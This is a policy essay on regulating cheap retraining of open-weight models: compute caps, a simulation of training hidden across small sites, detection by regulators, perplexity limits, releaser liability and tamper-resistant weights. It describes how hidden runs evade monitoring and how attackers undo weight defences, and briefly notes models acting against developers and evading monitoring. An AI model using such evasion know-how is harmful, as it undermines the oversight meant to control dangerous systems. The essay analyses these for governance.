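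People could still use existing open models and lightly fine-tune them without permission. They would lose access to future models of DeepSeek-V3's size, and a company planning something like Thomson would need approval or a smaller run. Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would sacrifice useful abilities, impose costs on industry, risk leaks of sensitive information and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They argue that avoiding even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies these drawbacks. A reader who thinks the risk is far lower has much less reason to accept such broad restrictions. Scher and colleagues also admit that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt the treaty.

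Neither cap clearly covers a model trained on a stronger model's answers. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes adding the larger model's training compute to the distilled model's total. This is stricter than the distillation clause New York dropped, but the proposed limit of 10²⁷ FLOP is too high to affect any of the open models discussed here. Aguirre would also limit the speed at which a cluster runs a model to 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. This limit would cover some inference at deployment.

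### What 16 chips can do

Scher and colleagues would also ban groups of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. An H100 can perform about 9.9×10¹⁴ operations per second at 16-bit precision. At 40% utilization, the time that 16 of them need to reach the post-training cap is:

10²³ / (16 × 9.9×10¹⁴ × 0.4) = 1.58×10⁷ seconds, or 183 days

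A hundred such groups could do it in under two days if they divided the work perfectly. But 40% is too high for most reinforcement learning. At the 5% estimated for R1-Zero, one group would need about four years and a hundred groups about 15 days. Scher and colleagues assume faster chips and estimate that 16 H100s could perform 10²² operations in about a week. At that rate, 10²³ would take around ten weeks.

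The limit would therefore slow one group much more than it would slow many groups working together, because rollouts are easy to divide among them. The updates are more likely to be an obstacle. In the example run they take 4.0×10²¹ FLOP, which 16 H100s could perform in about 15 days at 20% utilization, so the coordinator could do them without using a monitored facility. But INTELLECT-3 used 128 chips for its updates, eight times the limit.

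### A simulation of hidden pretraining

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), another MIRI paper, tests whether someone could pretrain a large model on clusters too small to require registration under the draft treaty. The simulated developer places no more than 16 H100-equivalents at each site, connects the sites through 100-megabit internet lines, and trains for up to about two years while regulators search for the sites.

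In the basic version, each site holds a copy of the model and trains it on different text. After a number of steps (19 in several of the cheapest setups), the sites compress their changes, exchange them and average them. This needs little bandwidth, but the copies drift apart between exchanges and averaging them wastes some of the work. Rahman multiplies the operations performed by an efficiency factor, η, to account for these losses. A second factor, χ, accounts for the limited memory at each site, which forces the developer to train a smaller model on more text than would be ideal:

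useful compute = operations performed × η × χ

For one 34-site setup, η is 0.37 and χ is 0.625. The chips perform about 2.7×10²⁵ operations, equivalent to 10²⁵ in a single cluster. The resulting model is about as good as one trained with 6.4×10²⁴ operations in a well-planned central run.

| Target, after losses from distribution | Sites | Hardware cost | Useful compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3×10²⁴ |
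| DeepSeek-V3, 3.3×10²⁴ | 7 | $6.3 million | 3.3×10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | $31 million | 6.4×10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8×10²⁵ | 625 | $441 million | 1.2×10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1×10²⁵ |

The results for smaller runs are more convincing than those for the largest. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, so the 10²⁶ FLOP result is a long extrapolation. The largest real run of this type, Covenant-72B, used 4.8×10²³ FLOP. The simulation also assumes that the developer has enough good text and that all sites finish each round together. According to Rahman, the developer would still exceed the relevant thresholds if the run were shortened to six months.

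Rahman simulated pretraining, not reinforcement learning, because pretraining needs the most compute and communication. Someone who starts from downloaded weights skips that stage, and machines that only generate rollouts have no weight updates to average. Hiding a reinforcement learning run could therefore cost far less than the figures in the table.

### Registering chips and memory

Rahman recommends registering clusters by memory as well as speed. Fifty older A100 chips are about as fast as 16 H100s but have 4,000 GB of memory instead of 1,280, so they can hold a much larger model. Limiting unregistered clusters to 1,280 GB would raise the cost of the hidden 10²⁵ FLOP run by about half, and the developer would need around five times as many sites to produce an equally good model.

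The limit would also affect reinforcement learning on large open models. Updating all of a model's weights with a common method takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. A model with 32.5 billion parameters would need 520 GB, well below the limit, while DeepSeek-V3 would need about 10,700 GB. A coordinator training V3 could avoid registering only by splitting the updates among sites or training a small add-on. Contributors could avoid it more easily, because they can generate rollouts with just V3's weights, which take up 671 GB at 8-bit precision.

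Most owners would not have to register, because Rahman's limits exempt ordinary research workstations, standard eight-chip servers and machines with gaming cards. This keeps the burden low but also exempts most of the hardware that volunteers lend. Each eight-chip H100 or H200 machine in SYNTHETIC-2 would have been below both limits on its own.

A registry of individual chips would cover more of them, especially if new chips could prove their location. Rahman rates this as highly effective against private groups, though it would not reach most chips already in use. Short-notice inspections and rewards for whistleblowers would help too, because hundreds of sites need many workers, any of whom could report the operation. Volunteers are less likely to report anything if they don't know what their machines are working on.

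Internet monitoring looks much less promising. Traffic in the simulation is encrypted and stays below 40 megabits per second, and the developer can vary its timing and route it through other servers. Miahi's reinforcement learning run would have been even harder to recognize because its updates were about 82 MB. Capping everyone's bandwidth would hinder hidden training, but Rahman rejects a cap because it would disrupt ordinary internet use.

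### Finding a run and stopping it

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of training that people often confuse. Training is "distributed" if a central organization coordinates several distant clusters, and "decentralised" if a community supplies the machines and nobody is in charge. INTELLECT-2 had features of both, with outside contributors and a central coordinator.

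A company that wants to hide a distributed run can split it among several cloud providers, so that each sees only a modest customer. To detect this, the providers would have to compare data volumes and network addresses. Even then, the developer could make the pattern less obvious by exchanging updates less often. INTELLECT-1, an earlier Prime Intellect run, exchanged them only every 38 minutes, and Kryś and colleagues note that a developer could wait even longer.

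A community project is easier to find if it recruits in public, but could be harder to stop. In a fully decentralized network, if some machines shut down, the rest would reorganize and continue. Nobody had built such a training network when Kryś and colleagues wrote. For INTELLECT-2, a regulator could have ordered Prime Intellect to stop the updates.

They expect post-training to suit both arrangements particularly well. They also see benefits in community training, including cheaper access to AI, less concentration of power, and ways to learn from private data without collecting it in one place. Requiring every contributor to register would discourage these projects along with the dangerous ones.

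Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that computing policy researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz thought fears about detecting decentralized training were overstated. They argued that only about a dozen companies owned enough computing power to train a frontier model, even across many sites, so governments could track their chip purchases. This argument is strong for frontier pretraining but weak for the cheaper runs described here, and the article warns that reinforcement learning may make monitoring harder.

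### Testing what a model can do

Rules could also apply when tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, such as "High" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, regardless of its training compute. The developer would then have to add safeguards or hold back the release. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one demanding test in which novices attempt a series of steps in a simulated attack, some with the model's help and some without. Researchers measure how much the model improves the novices' success rate.

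A threshold on measured capability could catch a small model made dangerous with a few thousand dollars of reinforcement learning. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but doubt that anyone can reliably predict when dangerous ones will appear. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, warned in 2025 that capability tests were "not on track for the role they are expected to play". In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

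Testing every modified model would be impractical, even with the automated comparisons that Pacchiardi and colleagues proposed. Suppose one in 10,000 modified models is dangerous, and a cheap test detects 95% of dangerous models but wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. Among 10,000 models, it would flag about 200 safe ones and probably the dangerous one. A regulator could test the flagged models more carefully, but a hobbyist who made one might have to wait months or pay for an evaluation. Limiting the first test to widely used models, or those with large gains in a risky field, would reduce this burden but miss models that people share privately.

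### Regulating companies instead of models

Another approach is to regulate a company based on all its activities. California and New York consider a company's revenue, but only once it has trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. A law could drop the training-compute condition and cover any company whose AI spending or total computing power passed some level.

Anthropic's own models are the best argument for a rule based on the company. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, often far less, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Some of these models advanced the frontier. Unless inherited compute raises their totals, such models would fall outside both states' definition of a frontier model. A company-based rule would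 cover all of Anthropic's models, including those the company uses only internally.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose limiting the total compute that a company uses to improve AI, so that it can't avoid the limit by moving compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Counting all of the company's work would be simplest, but they would exempt some safety research, narrow product development and outside access to models. When in doubt, they would rather count harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress.

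They also treat activities that need little compute as negligible, which makes sense inside a frontier company. At 30% utilization, a company with 100,000 H100s could match the compute used for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning in about 11 minutes. The same amount of compute can greatly improve a downloaded model, but a rule that covered only large AI companies would not apply to a small group doing this. For the same reason, the rule would place almost no new burden on ordinary users of open models.

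### Limiting how well a model predicts text

OpenAI has suggested a different measure. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text. To calculate it, a tester gives the model text it has not seen and records the probability, p, that it assigned to each token that actually came next. For N tokens:

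log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

A lower log-perplexity means better predictions. If a model always gives the correct token a probability of one half, its log-perplexity is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki expects further major abilities to emerge as log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they won't cross until they have better ways to understand and monitor their models.

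A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for every frontier company to accept limits that would loosen as safety methods improved. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that they did not propose a first limit or say who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

A perplexity limit would catch a model that a developer had pretrained unusually efficiently, which a compute threshold can miss. But perplexity is measured before reinforcement learning, which *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), lists as one of three drawbacks. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining score, but Anthropic's index of overall ability rated them 127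 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 137 on the index to o3's 149. A perplexity limit could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

Kaplan also thinks companies could make the score worse on purpose without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It would lose little usefulness, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z. An auditor would notice this, but subtler changes might be harder to identify.

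Even honestly reported scores can be hard to compare, because companies divide text into tokens differently. David Manheim notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its score per token. For example, if two models give a sentence the same total log-probability of −6, the one that splits it into 6 tokens scores 1.0 and the one that splits it into 9 scores 0.67. Averaging per character instead would remove this difference.

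Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies toward reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater risk of models acting against their developers' intentions. According to the Chinese report, Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and flaws in some of them contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track the finished model's overall ability, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

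OpenAI's history suggests that the push toward reinforcement learning could be strong. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the published scores that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining. Larsen and colleagues think current pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human. They still support a perplexity limit because it would slow one source of progress and could lead to broader rules. They would also restrict research into better pretraining algorithms, because companies could otherwise save up improvements and use them all as soon as the limit was lifted.

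A perplexity limit would not directly affect someone retraining an open model, because the pretrained score of a model such as Qwen 2.5 32B stays the same however much reinforcement learning an outsider adds. But if companies responded to the limit by developing and publishing better reinforcement learning methods, outsiders could apply those methods to weights they had already downloaded.

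## Responsibility of those who release the weights

Prime Intellect and Thomson Reuters both started from models that Alibaba had trained and published. If someone trained such a model to attack hospitals, most people would blame that person first. Alibaba's responsibility would depend on whether its release contributed to the harm, whether it could have foreseen the training, whether it could have prevented the result, and whether any law required it to try.

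Developers who release the weights usually contribute a lot to the retrained model. By the estimates above, Alibaba supplied about 89% of the compute behind Thomson, and V3's pretraining took more than 99% of the compute behind R1-Zero. But compute is a poor measure of responsibility, since R1-Zero's large gain on AIME came during the last 1%. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, suggest keeping a copy of the original model and checking whether it produces the same harmful output. If it never does, the retraining introduced the behaviour. After reinforcement learning, the result will often be less clear. If the original gives a harmful answer once in a hundred attempts and the retrained version gives it half the time, both developers contributed.

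Those who release a model's weights can foresee that others will train it further. DeepSeek's terms for R1 explicitly allow modification and the use of its outputs to train other models. Releasers can also expect reinforcement learning to improve a model's performance on tasks that an automatic check can score, though they can't know who will do the training or for what purpose.

A company can prevent harm mainly before release, when it can still filter the training data, test the model as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, or keep the weights private. After release, it can warn people and hold back its next model, but it can't recall the weights.

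### California's vetoed bill

California nearly made original developers responsible for later versions of their models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model would have counted as the developer of a new one only if the fine-tuning used at least 3×10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. At Heim and Koessler's rate, 3×10²⁵ operations cost about $21 million, so fine-tuning that reached the compute threshold would normally have exceeded the cost threshold too.

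Below those limits, the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor any "derivative" caused critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing $500 million in damage. Its safety plan would have had to explain how it tested for the risks of later modifications. It could not have released the model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable such harm. It would have had to be able to shut down the derivatives it controlled, but not those that others controlled after it published its weights.

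Among fine-tuned copies, the definition of a derivative included only those whose fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the $3,700 example run would not have produced a derivative. But the duty to test for later modifications had no minimum cost, and a harm still counted if the original model materially enabled it, so a developer would have been unwise to ignore cheap reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* points out that the person doing that training would have had no duties.

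The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024, AGORA copy) would have let the state seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation that caused harm. It would also have barred developers from using contracts to shift their liability to users.

California's governor objected in his veto message on SB 1047 that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller specialized models might be just as dangerous (Newsom, 2024). He did not mention derivatives or open weights, so he took no position there on whether those who release weights should be responsible for later training. SB 53, the bill's successor, has no comparable duty of care for derivatives. Even SB 1047 would not have covered DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3.5 or Llama 3.1 405B, since each took less than 10²⁶ operations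 to train.

### What the EU expects releasers to foresee

The European Commission moves safety duties to someone who modifies a systemic-risk model with more than a third of its original compute because the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such a modification will change the risk (paragraph 65 of its guidelines). It does not necessarily follow that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller changes and remains responsible for them.

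Even if large changes to a model are unforeseeable, it doesn't follow that every small one is foreseeable. The guidelines also never say that the original provider counts as the provider of a version that an outsider has lightly modified, so there may be no one who has to test that version.

A narrower reading of the AI Act is easier to defend. It would require the releaser to assess the likely effects of cheap training before release, but not to test every version that others make. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes "reasonably foreseeable negative effects". A company that publishes the weights of a systemic-risk model knows that outsiders will retrain them, so a risk assessment that ignores retraining is incomplete. The Code of Practice supports this reading because it includes a safety margin for later improvements. Even this duty would not apply to DeepSeek-V3 or Qwen3.5,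 which fall below the threshold for systemic risk, unless the Commission designated them.

Compute is also a weak guide to what a company can foresee. DeepSeek had used R1-series models to train V3's chat version, so it could hardly have called R1-Zero's gains a surprise, regardless of how much compute they took relative to V3. The results of a small run with a new training method might be much harder to predict than those of a large run with a familiar one.

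Hacker and Holweg would move duties to the modifier more often. They combine the one-third limit with "consequence scanning", a review of whether a change adds new risks or makes existing ones worse. They think reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback generally changes a model enough to make the modifier a new provider, even below the one-third limit. They don't discuss training with verifiable rewards separately, but the same test could apply. It would place the duty on whoever chose the training, usually the coordinator in a distributed run. But the coordinator may be a small or anonymous group that can't carry out serious safety tests.

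### Product liability

The guidelines do not apply to liability law, which determines who must compensate a victim. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A victim has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

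The directive exempts open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. Software loses this exemption if the supplier charges for it or requires personal data for anything beyond security and compatibility. It is less clear whether the exemption covers weights that a large company gives away. The directive's definition of commercial supply includes products provided free of charge, and Alibaba might publish Qwen partly to attract customers to its cloud services. A university that publishes a research model has a much stronger claim to the exemption. If a company then builds the university's model into a commercial product, the company, but not the university, can be liable for defects in the model.

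Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, becomes the manufacturer of the modified version. Where safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and also adds to or changes the danger.

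The first condition could reward a releaser for writing a poor risk assessment. Suppose a start-up trains an open model to give medical advice. If the releaser's assessment predicted this, the change might not count as substantial, and the start-up would not become the manufacturer in this way (though it could still be liable for a medical app it developed itself). If the assessment did not predict it, the releaser could more easily pass responsibility to the start-up. Courts can limit this incentive, because they judge whether a product is defective by its reasonably foreseeable use, whatever the releaser wrote down.

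Hacker and Holweg would avoid the problem by using the AI Act's test, so that anyone who becomes a new provider under the Act would automatically become a new manufacturer under the directive. This would be simpler, but if regulators relied only on the one-third limit, almost no reinforcement learning run would create a new manufacturer.

A manufacturer remains liable for defects caused by substantial modifications within its control, including those it "authorises or consents to". An open licence authorizes everyone to modify the model, so, taken literally, the rule could make a commercial releaser liable for defects that strangers introduced. Courts will probably want something more specific than a general licence, since otherwise the rule for outside modifiers would hardly ever apply to open models. Under a recital, failing to prohibit the addition of a component is not consent, but the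 recital doesn't cover licences to modify.

Even when the directive applies, it covers only some harms. People can claim for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. A company that loses money in a cyberattack cannot claim. If a defect and a criminal's actions together cause an injury, the criminal's part does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim, but the victim must still establish the defect. The ability to learn new tasks through further training is not obviously a defect, since it is one of the main reasons people download open models.

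Models already on the market stay under the old rules, although a substantially modified version released later would count as a new product. National laws may also be late. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) found that, five days before the deadline, Austria's parliament had no government bill to apply the directive.

For other harms, such as defamation or discrimination, victims depend on national law. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that EU lawmakers are divided over reviving such rules. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) talks to one of those lawmakers, Brando Benifei, about the gaps the withdrawal left.

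### Negligence in the United States

US victims would mostly rely on state law. California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. The state Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, which analyzes an early draft of the bill, cites this rule. SB 1047's standard of reasonable care was therefore familiar, but the bill would have spelled out what that care required and let the state sue.

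A victim generally has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and caused the injury by doing so. Someone else's crime can break the chain of causation, but usually not if the risk of that crime was what made the defendant's conduct careless. Product liability law has a similar principle. Hacker and Holweg cite a 1995 Ohio case in which the court accepted that a design can be defective if it fails to prevent a foreseeable misuse, but stressed that manufacturers are not responsible for every misuse. It is still uncertain how courts would apply these principles to weights that a stranger has retrained.

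One traditional test, from a 1947 case about a drifting barge, compares the burden of a precaution, B, with the harm it is expected to prevent. Leaving out the precaution is careless if:

B < P × L

A precaution is justified if it costs less than the size of the possible loss multiplied by the amount by which the precaution lowers its probability. Suppose a misused model could cause $50 billion in damage. A worst-case test costing $1 million would be worthwhile if it lowered the probability of that damage by more than 1 in 50,000, for example by leading the company to withhold a dangerous model. If releasing the model would bring $2 billion in public benefits, withholding it would be justified only if that lowered the probability by more than 4 percentage points. These figures are invented, and nobody knows with any confidence how much a precaution would lower the probability, but a duty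 to test is much easier to establish than a duty not to release.

### What releasers do in practice

Most developers who release weights reserve few rights. DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence and OpenAI published gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, and both licences let anyone modify and redistribute the models. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 prohibits certain uses and requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission.

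According to the European Commission, a licence that sets limits based on the number of users does not qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption. The Commission does accept specific safety terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, if the terms are proportionate and don't single out particular groups. A releaser may also verify users' identities before a download, as long as it does not discriminate by country of origin and uses any personal data only for security. A releaser could therefore forbid the use of its model for weapons and keep the exemption, but it would lose the exemption if it forbade all further training.

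Such licence terms might deter a company with a reputation to protect, but would do little to deter an anonymous group. A licence also cannot remove the releaser's liability to injured people under the EU directive.

Developers' practice before release varies more. OpenAI did worst-case training on gpt-oss, while Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. OpenAI signed the EU's Code of Practice in 2025, Meta declined, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba was among the first signatories. Z.ai wrote a guide to open releases with Concordia AI, but Chinese developers have no legal obligation to follow it.

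### Weights that resist further training

A releaser would have more control if it could make its weights hard to retrain. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, tested ten earlier defences on Llama 3.1 8B, and ordinary fine-tuning defeated all of them. They measured how many training steps a model needed to exceed 60% on a test of hazardous biology knowledge. With one defence, TAR, the model needed 510 steps when the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was very low, but only about 66 at a higher rate. Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data worked best, but even that model passed 60% after about 126 steps at the highest rate tested.

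Their own method, SpecDef, makes training unstable. The largest safe learning rate is roughly 1/L, where L measures how sharply the model's error curves as the weights change. SpecDef multiplies the largest values in a few of the model's layers by a factor α and adds new layers that cancel the effect. The model's answers stay almost the same, but L becomes so large that a normal update ruins the model and a safe one is too small to teach it anything. With α at 10,000, the 8-billion-parameter model collapsed in every attempt to retrain it on hazardous biology with AdamW, a standard training algorithm. With Muon, another algorithm, some attempts avoided collapse until α reached 100,000. The protected model's ordinary test scores changed by about a point at most. The method also worked on the smaller gpt-oss model.

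This protects against careless users more than determined ones. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can simply merge the added layers back into the original ones. They also prove that a better-hidden version would not solve the problem. An attacker can split each protected layer into k layers and spread the multiplication among them:

α → α^(1/k)

With α at 10,000 and k at 4, each layer's multiplier falls to 10, which makes the model much easier to train. If the releaser raises α to 100 million, the attacker needs eight layers instead of four to keep the multiplier at 10. The releaser has to square α each time the attacker doubles the number of layers, while the attacker's model grows only in proportion to k. The proof covers any defence that works by slowing training in this way.

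SpecDef blocks useful training as well as harmful training. A medical researcher and a weapons maker would face the same obstacle, and the researcher is more likely to give up. Rosati and colleagues tested fine-tuning on examples but not reinforcement learning, although it updates the weights in a similar way. They also did not test attackers who train a different model on the protected model's answers.

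### For and against holding releasers responsible

The case for holding the releaser responsible is that, at the time of release, it knows the model best, expects others to improve it, and is the last party able to keep the weights private. Victims may never identify the person who retrained the model. If the releaser pays nothing for later harm, it has little financial reason to pay for worst-case tests or delay a release.

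Releasers can argue that they don't choose what others train and can't watch them do it. Gomes (2026) notes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than two million models by 2025. No releaser could inspect every version of its model there, let alone the versions people keep private. This is a good reason not to make releasers responsible for supervising users, but it doesn't excuse them from testing their models before release.

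Gomes also stresses the public benefits of open weights, especially for countries without much computing power. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those have the specialized chips that AI models need. Open weights let institutions elsewhere adapt a model to local needs without sending private data abroad. Gomes would prefer safeguards built into chips and backed by an international institution, arguing that restricting releases could push people toward unsupervised channels. The evidence for this shift comes largely from export controls, including a US case involving at least $160 million of smuggled Nvidia chips. That evidence is weaker for weights, because an unpublished model is harder to obtain than a chip on sale in another country. Still, open release has real benefits, which would be lost if a liability rule deterred companies from it.

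### If every releaser points to the others

Developers who release weights can also argue that withholding a model achieves nothing if similar ones are available. Suppose four companies publish equally capable models and an attacker uses one of them. Each company can truthfully say that the attacker would otherwise have used another company's model. Together, these statements imply that no company contributed, although the attack could not have happened if all four had kept their weights private.

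One way to divide responsibility is to average each company's contribution over every possible order of release. The company that releases first adds the whole risk, and the other three add nothing. Each company comes first in a quarter of the orders, so each receives a quarter of the responsibility.

The order of release also matters. If three equally capable models are already public, a fourth adds little risk, so its developer has a good argument for releasing it. The first company to release can't make that argument. A company that only expects its rivals to release soon has a weak version of it, because its rivals may expect the same of it, and acting on that expectation would make it come true.

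A similar score does not prove that two models are equally dangerous. The new model may be easier to improve, as models that have only been pretrained often are, or cheap enough to run on many more machines. A fair comparison would require giving both models the same further training and measuring them against a fixed danger level.

Under SB 1047, a developer would not have been responsible for harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, but other covered models and their derivatives would not have counted as alternative sources. The developer could have pointed to a textbook, for example, but not to a rival's model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It could still have pointed to DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3.5 or any other model below that threshold, however much outsiders had since improved it.
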